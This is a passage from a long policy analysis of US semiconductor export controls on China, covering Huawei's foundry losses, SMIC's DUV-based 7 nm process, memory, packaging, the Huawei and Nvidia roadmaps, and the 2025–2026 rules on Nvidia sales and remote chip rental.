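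### How Huawei lost its foundry

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, citing alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran. Anyone supplying a foreign organisation on the list with American goods, software or technology needs a licence. Huawei lost access to Google's phone services and many American parts. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, because the listing mostly covered goods from the United States and the chips came from Taiwan.

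The department closed this gap in May 2020 by extending an older rule, the foreign direct product rule, under which American law can cover items made abroad with American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, such as those that etch or inspect wafers, so TSMC now needed an American licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other firms, so that Huawei could not buy similar ones instead. A foundry that ignored the rule would have risked losing its American machines and spare parts, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

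Huawei relied on its stockpile of chips and then bought phone chips from the American firm Qualcomm, which had a licence only for 4G models. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Huawei-designed chip that SMIC had made on its second 7 nm process, called N+2. The chip used an older generation of technology than the 5 nm TSMC chip in Huawei's 2020 flagship phone. The Mate 60 Pro nevertheless embarrassed Washington, where some people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

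Huawei's Ascend AI chips depended on foreign factories for longer. The best of them in 2025, the 910C, contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) for Huawei this way. The Ascend 950, from 2026, is the first of Huawei's main AI chips to rely heavily on SMIC.

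### Controls on a whole country

In October 2022 the United States extended its controls from particular companies to China as a whole. Sellers needed a licence to supply any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, or any equipment for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 nm or below, or memory chips beyond certain limits. American citizens and residents could no longer help such factories without permission, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of some plants within days. The foreign direct product rule also applied, so Chinese designers could not order powerful AI chips from TSMC.

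Nvidia responded by making a version with slower links between chips, which put it just under the limit. In October 2023 the United States removed that option by basing the limit on processing power alone. In December 2024 it added HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need, to its export controls and put about 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools, but exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan because those countries had adopted their own controls.

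The United States needed other countries' help to block China's access to chipmaking tools, because no American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld a licence for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2019, and no such machine has legally gone to China since. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began to require them for the better models of immersion DUV machine, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water that sharpens the image.

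The controls still have gaps. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Some Chinese factories may still buy an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to stop those sales. The allies' rules also differ in detail. To stack chips, manufacturers etch deep holes through the silicon for vertical wiring. According to Epoch AI, export controls restrict the American firm Lam Research from selling China tools for this step, while its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron can sell them freely.

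### Design software

Huawei has designed several generations of chips without new software from Synopsys or Cadence, the American market leaders. It uses tools that it built with SMIC and Chinese universities. These tools are good enough to design chips for commercial products, but they probably limit what Huawei's engineers can do. TSMC offers designers different sets of ready-made circuit blocks, some designed to be compact and others to be fast. STEEL Team and colleagues found only one set in the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone chip of late 2025, and attribute this partly to weaker design software.

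Most other Chinese chip designers still use American design software. This left them exposed in 2025, when the United States broadly restricted sales of the software to China, then lifted the restriction within two months as part of a trade deal. China's lag in design software is hard to measure in years because Huawei's tools are private and suited to its own products.

### Lithography

China is furthest behind in lithography. ASML sells every EUV machine and about 99% of immersion machines. Shanghai's SMEE, which the state has backed since 2002, has never sold many machines for the demanding steps of chipmaking. Yuliangsheng, a newer firm with links to Huawei, has done better, but Tom's Hardware compares its best machine to one ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips.

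In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion lithography machines. That is earlier than the 2027 date previous reports gave for Yuliangsheng. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at only about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. According to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, most Chinese production lines still use machines from ASML or Nikon of Japan.

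China has generated EUV light but has not made chips with it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project had built a prototype in Shenzhen with help from former ASML engineers, partly from second-hand ASML parts. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that this source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using a 15-watt source would produce very little.

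In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews two South Korean professors who suspect ulterior motives behind China's announcements of EUV progress. One thinks China wants to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless, and the other thinks research teams need to justify their state funding. Experts in the same article doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

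The AI Futures Project reaches a similar answer by comparing China's progress with ASML's. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and the first 5 nm chips made with EUV followed 23 years later, in 2020. If China began in earnest between 2015 and 2021, the same pace would put its first such chips between 2038 and 2044. The group's second method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which the group considers comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years from that point, which suggests 2037 to 2039 for China. The two methods give dates from 2032 to 2038 for Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips at scale.

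ASML's experience is a weak basis for a forecast because it is only one case. Chinese engineers already know which approach worked, they can hire people who have done the job, and AI may speed up their research. On the other hand, ASML had TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines, and suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world. Chinese EUV in the early 2030s seems possible, but China would have to move about twice as fast as ASML did.

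For photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, China depends almost as heavily on Japan. Chinese producers have less than 1% of their home market even for the types used with older DUV machines. Some are now developing more advanced types. Tom's Hardware describes patents from a Chinese firm, Skyverse, for a chemistry similar to one a leading Japanese supplier uses for EUV.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

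DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, and even with immersion a single exposure cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nm from centre to centre. SMIC's latest process, N+3, needs some lines only 32 nm apart. The factory gets there by printing a coarse pattern and then splitting it twice, a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary ridges 128 nm apart.
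2. Another machine coats everything with a thin film. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each ridge.
3. The factory dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, so the spacing has halved to 64 nm.
4. The walls serve as ridges for a second round, which halves the spacing again to 32 nm.

Further exposures then cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. Every extra step adds expense, takes machine time and could misalign two patterns by a nanometre or so. The method also keeps SMIC dependent on foreign equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China makes its 7 nm chips on ASML machines that it stockpiled before the restrictions.

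The results are better than most people expected in 2020. STEEL Team and colleagues measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on the Kirin 9030, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, a 2020 process that does use EUV. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's newest chips use, has about 224 million. Power consumption is a bigger weakness. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of the difference comes from Apple's better design.

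TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that comes close to 5 nm, though some reports call it a 5 nm process. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, TechInsights found that N+3 still falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. STEEL Team and colleagues expect the next version, N+4, to match TSMC's 5 nm density, and Epoch AI expects it to reach Huawei's AI chips in late 2028. TSMC was making 5 nm chips in 2020, so SMIC would be about eight years behind. N+4 would also be close to the limit of what DUV can do at a bearable cost.

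### Why large chips are harder to make

AI chips are much larger than phone chips, and a factory that does well with small chips may still struggle with large ones. The share of dies on a wafer that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has no defect is

yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these chips work, the defect density D is −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that figure to larger dies on a standard 300 mm wafer, ignoring the space lost at the edges.

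| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 361 |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 62 |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 19 |
| Close to the largest die a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% | 11 |

One wafer gives 11 working dies of 800 mm², but enough working 400 mm² dies to make 31 pairs with the same area as the large die, because a defect in a ​smaller die ruins only half as much silicon. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the dies of the Ascend 950 once it had to depend on SMIC. SMIC's actual yields are secret, so the 70% figure is an assumption. Designers can also switch off the faulty parts of some damaged dies and sell them, so real losses may be smaller than calculated.

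### Memory

CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to company figures in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A worldwide shortage has raised memory prices, so output grew less than revenue. CXMT's ordinary memory is good enough for Huawei's most expensive phones, although STEEL Team and colleagues also found Samsung memory in some of them.

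HBM is much harder to make, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Huawei is likely to use up its share in 2026. After that it will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028.

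Huawei has designed its products around the shortage of HBM. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR seems to use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT makes in quantity. It is meant for the stage in which an AI model processes a user's prompt, when calculation matters more than memory speed. Huawei saves HBM for the 950DT, which suits the next stage, when the model generates the answer.

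### Packaging

Packaging is a Chinese strength. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign firms for decades and have the experience and scale. The difficult part is joining dies face to face with thousands of tiny copper contacts, which engineers call hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC already does this, but with chips that run cooler and tolerate more defects than processors.

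Most of the machines for hybrid bonding come from Europe and Japan, and export controls cover few of them. Chinese firms are buying heavily. At Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. A Chinese toolmaker, Naura, unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

### Programming tools

AI developers write their programs with software from the chip's maker. Nvidia's software, CUDA, dates from 2007, and most AI researchers learned the field using it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is harder to use. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run.

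Huawei has since published much of CANN's code, and it built the Ascend 950 to handle programs organised as they are in CUDA. No foreign government can withhold CANN, so in one sense China is already independent in software, though it gets less work out of each chip as a result. The software lag could shrink faster than the others, since improving software takes programmers and demanding customers rather than machines that China cannot buy. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips also have good reason to help.

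### Huawei's roadmap and Nvidia's

Huawei has published plans for its AI chips up to 2030. It intends to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI compared these plans with Nvidia's. The performance figures below are in petaflops, or thousand trillion calculations per second, using the very short (4-bit) numbers often used to run AI models.

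| Year | Huawei's main chip | Petaflops | Nvidia's main chip | Petaflops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | 2 | B300 | 13.5 | 6.75 |
| 2027 | Ascend 950 | 2 | Rubin | 35 | 17.5 |
| 2028 | Ascend 960 | 4 | Rubin Ultra | about 38 | about 9.5 |

The 2028 figure for Nvidia is an estimate, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 18. Measured in time, Huawei stays three to four years behind Nvidia throughout. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 appeared.

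McGuire made a similar comparison in December 2025, while arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Epoch AI's work does not mention that analysis, but comparing the two sets of figures shows what has changed.

| Estimate | McGuire, central case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
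| Nvidia AI chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | just under 4% |

Huawei made about twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire thought likely, matching a scenario meant to be extreme. This barely changes McGuire's conclusion, because Nvidia's lead in computing power is so large that doubling Huawei's output changes its share by only a percentage point or two. McGuire noticed that the Ascend 950 was weaker than the 910C by the usual measure and suspected that TSMC had done most of the work on the older chips. The teardown and the smaller dies support that suspicion.

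Huawei still relies on foreign parts for much of its output. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 output at 1.5 million chips. Of these, about 430,000 use the old 910C design with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and about 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which have slower memory. Only the remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

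These percentages are comparisons on paper, and they may be unfair to Huawei because it makes up for some of the weakness of each chip by connecting far more of them into a single system than Nvidia does. A Huawei product due in late 2026 connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But data slows down when it travels between distant parts of such a large system, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much.

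In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding, so that an older process can fit as many transistors into the same area as a newer one. The first AI chip to use it should arrive in 2030, and Huawei hopes to reach the equivalent of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Yield is again the obstacle. If a factory bonds untested dies, both must be good. At the defect rate above, both are good in about half of the stacked phone chips but in fewer than 2% of pairs at 800 mm². Nvidia expects to stack more advanced layers two years earlier than Huawei.

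### The shortages of November 2026

SMIC cannot keep up with demand. In July, Chinese designers were competing for the same few production lines (Liang and Li 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). By August, SMIC had used the shortage to raise prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). By late November, SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst interviewed in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026).

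SMIC will not be able to expand quickly. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in mid-November that some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive. He expects memory supply to catch up with demand only in the second half of 2028 or shortly before (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Customers elsewhere face shortages too, so full factories alone do not prove that the controls are working. But a Chinese company that cannot get enough chips from SMIC has few other suppliers.

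The American rule of November 2026 removed one of those places. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, explains that Chinese designers can no longer send many chips of 16 nm or below to foreign foundries without a licence. Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the rule took effect, and those of Biren, another designer, fell almost 25% six days later. The rule also makes Nvidia's chips harder for Chinese companies to use, which could help Chinese designers, but investors seem to have worried more about who would manufacture the Chinese chips.

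### Did the controls create the industry?

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the export controls got Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, which decades of government urging had failed to do. The companies had mostly refused because foreign products were better, but they began to buy Chinese ones once they feared being cut off. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition they have 40%.

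On the other reading, China would have built its own chip industry anyway, and the controls have only made this slower and more expensive. China founded SMEE in 2002 to build lithography machines and launched another national programme for chipmaking tools in 2008. It set up a large state investment fund in 2014 and in 2015 adopted Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for the country to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025. CSIS estimates that China has spent about $150 billion in public money since then. McGuire makes the same case for AI chips, pointing out that Huawei's share of computing power is tiny and that SMIC has not got past 7 nm.

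Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. The money and ambition clearly came before the controls, but they had not been enough, since China was supplying only about 30% of its own chips by 2025. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers and foundries more customers, and such companies learn mostly from their customers. Huawei is the best example. It gave its hardest manufacturing work to TSMC until 2020, and since then its engineers have helped SMIC improve.

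Comparing the layers gives a rough test of whether controls drive substitution. If they do, Chinese firms should have gained most where foreign supply stopped and least where it continued. Photoresist fits this pattern, since Japan still sells it and Chinese producers have almost none of the market. Packaging equipment also fits, since Chinese firms are buying more of it from abroad. Older chips fit less well. Most are not subject to the controls, but Chinese buyers have switched to domestic ones anyway, partly on government orders and partly out of fear that the controls will spread. EUV machines are so difficult to build that demand alone cannot produce them. The Chinese toolmakers' rising market share slightly overstates their progress, because a ban on some foreign tools raises the Chinese share of the remaining sales even if Chinese firms sell no more than before.

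The controls have probably given China a larger domestic chip industry but less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Without them, Huawei would probably be ordering 3 nm chips from TSMC, and SMIC would be a much less capable company. Whether China ends up ahead depends mainly on lithography, where the evidence points to the late 2030s. Meanwhile, STEEL Team and colleagues report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its best processes to a rival, Hua Hong, which spreads the knowledge within China and means that sanctions on SMIC alone would now achieve less.

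### How complete the split is

The chip industry has split in some layers but has barely begun to split in others. The table shows what foreign suppliers have already stopped selling to China and, separately, what China could manage if they stopped selling it everything.

| Layer | Have foreign suppliers cut China off? | Could China carry on alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Only Huawei and other listed firms | Huawei already does, with weaker tools |
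| Lithography | From EUV and the better immersion machines | Only with machines it already has, while spare parts last |
| Photoresist | No | Not once stocks run out |
| Foundry | From AI chips, and now from many other advanced ones | Yes at 7 nm, in small volumes and on foreign machines |
| HBM | Yes, apart from smuggling | In small volumes, two generations behind |
| Packaging | Mostly not | Yes for ordinary work; new bonding methods need foreign machines |
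| Programming tools | No, but China needs Nvidia chips to use the best ones | Yes, with less work from each chip |

American companies have not entirely stopped buying from Chinese chipmakers. In the third quarter of 2026, 7.8% of SMIC's revenue came from the United States (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). China also has about half of the world's capacity for making older chips, so a complete break would hurt both sides.

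In the earlier model of trade and war, the controls lowered China's expectation of future access (p) within a few years, while its potential loss from a cut-off (S) is falling much more slowly. For the next decade or so, China will be in the position that Copeland considers dangerous, still dependent on foreign suppliers but no longer confident that it can buy from them. One mitigating fact is that China has already lost the best chips and machines, so the threat of losing them can no longer provoke or restrain it. The supplies it could still lose come largely from Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments have so far been less willing than the American government to cut it off.

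## Nvidia's sales to China and the limits of managed dependence

China could still get foreign AI chips after losing TSMC. For most of the time since 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips weaker than the best ones and rent the best ones in other countries' data centres. Supporters of this policy of managed dependence, the main alternative to a full split, hoped that China would keep building its AI on American hardware, which the United States could restrict whenever it chose. By November 2026 the policy had largely broken down, and the Chinese government had done about as much as the American government to end it.

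### The case for selling weaker chips

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that the United States would sell China its fourth-best chip so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chip and the software that runs on it, above all Nvidia's CUDA. A company that has written its programs for CUDA must rewrite and retest much of its code to move to Huawei's chips, and it has little reason to do so while it can still buy Nvidia's.

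Supporters expected this to give the United States influence over Chinese AI and to hold Huawei back, since Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its research and find faults in its software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the best-known advocate. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports his argument that American companies competing abroad help push back Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also had a commercial interest in the sales.

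Opponents of the sales think the chips help China more than dependence on them hurts it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wants to keep advanced chips from a country he calls America's "foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). McGuire, who made the earlier comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's output, opposed the sales because China cannot make nearly enough computing power itself.

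Opponents also point to military use. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them. Huang replied in 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. That may be true, but the same risk should deter the Chinese government from letting its AI companies depend on Nvidia, which undermines the rest of his case.

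The claim that sales weaken Huawei depends on whether Nvidia chips replace Huawei chips, and at the moment they mostly don't. SMIC's advanced lines are full and Huawei sells everything it can make, so imported Nvidia chips add to China's total. Sales would hurt Huawei more in a few years, once it has chips to spare, though they may already be slowing the improvement of its software. The military argument against sales also has limits, because an army that wants a few thousand chips for targeting or simulation can get them from Huawei's output, whatever Nvidia does. Opponents have a stronger case about the largest AI models, which depend heavily on the total amount of computing power.

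### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules limited chips by processing power. The US government measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H20 scores 2,368, about 15% of the H100's 15,832. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is much better at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones.

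In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use. In July, during trade talks with China and after lobbying by Huang, the US government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

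By then the Chinese government had turned against the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior Chinese officials and contributed to their response. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, even though sales were legal again.

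### The H200 in 2026

The United States then offered a better chip. After a summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader, in late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has between six and seven times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department's new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence for such chips, and now they would consider each application on its merits. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and sets several conditions:

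- The seller may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller says.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

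The testing requirement meant that chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going on to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on them as they entered. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxed the chips as imports.

By May 2026, when Trump and Xi held another summit, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but few chips followed. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, insisted on approving every purchase itself. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to an August article in Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The article cites a Financial Times report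 that ByteDance and Tencent had just received about 10,000 chips each. American licences allowed some buyers up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of these to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. An H200 does roughly twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, so the stockpile was equivalent to about 1.2 million Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. The Chinese government was keeping out nearly as much computing power as Huawei was expected to add that year.

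Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The reluctance to buy H200s came from the government, which did not want to rely on American technology.

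The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. Huawei's chips are least adequate for training, so American chips would fill that gap while Huawei and its Chinese competitors kept the inference market. China would then benefit from American chips without most of its developers coming to depend on them, which is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick intended.

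### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s and similar chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. China's import restrictions alone would be enough to explain it, but political pressure in Washington had also grown.

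Huang had resigned the week before, partly over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. His resignation weakened the main advocate of sales while the administration was divided over them. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said that national security was greatly changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but the shipments did not resume that month. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore interviewed by Kok and colleagues, thinks the main lesson for China is that it cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

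### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could therefore lawfully let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could lawfully ship to China, a consequence the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Megaspeed built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

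Chinese companies came to rent much of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that these data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the 30% and one million figures are both right, Chinese companies had about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in all, but the two organisations may be counting different things.

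The projected growth of 1.8 million H100-equivalents matters more than the existing stock. Adding that much capacity with Ascend 950s would take about 3.6 million chips, more than twice Huawei's entire output for 2026. Renting was also the quickest way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the January rule did not allow them to import.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS published a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls in this way, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. It also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts using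 them for such customers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not treat every rental as an export.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is 758 H200s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would fill roughly three racks. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit rules out large training runs but still lets operators serve small customers. The limit also applies when one customer's work is spread over several sites, if the sites are linked and share the work. The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people are exempt.

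Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one could face restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about which of these past arrangements were legal are open to challenge.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

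A separate change affects foundries. An existing rule required them to presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer the United States had not approved was a restricted AI chip, unless certain evidence showed otherwise. The new rule accepts less evidence when the designer or its parent company is in one of the affected countries. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make a car or phone chip on an advanced process may therefore need a licence, even though the chip is not for AI. This change restricts China's ability to design its own chips, so it would work against the supposed aim of keeping China dependent on American chips only if Chinese designers could use another foundry, and SMIC currently has little capacity for them.

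Unusually, the BIS (2026) announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule. McGuire concluded that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was blocking action on chip exports. Chinese buyers' access therefore depended on which department prevailed in Washington, as well as on what the president had agreed with Xi.

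### Early effects

Tencent and Alibaba responded within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. An analyst at Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they own little hardware and may have to rent it from larger Chinese rivals.

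Lenders and suppliers also pulled back. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that the American server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers in the region that they could not deliver servers already on order. They also report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Some of that business may come back if the government grants licences.

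SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may move their training to China and do more of their inference abroad. This would fit the rule's design, because a company can answer users' questions with small groups of chips in many places, while training works best with large numbers of chips close together. It would also disrupt the Chinese government's plan to use American chips for training and Chinese ones for inference. Nanos and colleagues point out that a large gap remains, since Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

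China's Commerce Ministry objected that the rule interfered with normal trade, but China did not retaliate immediately. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese analysts who expect the shortage to speed up the move to domestic chips. One of them, Xiang Ligang, also accepts that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time.

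### Bills before Congress

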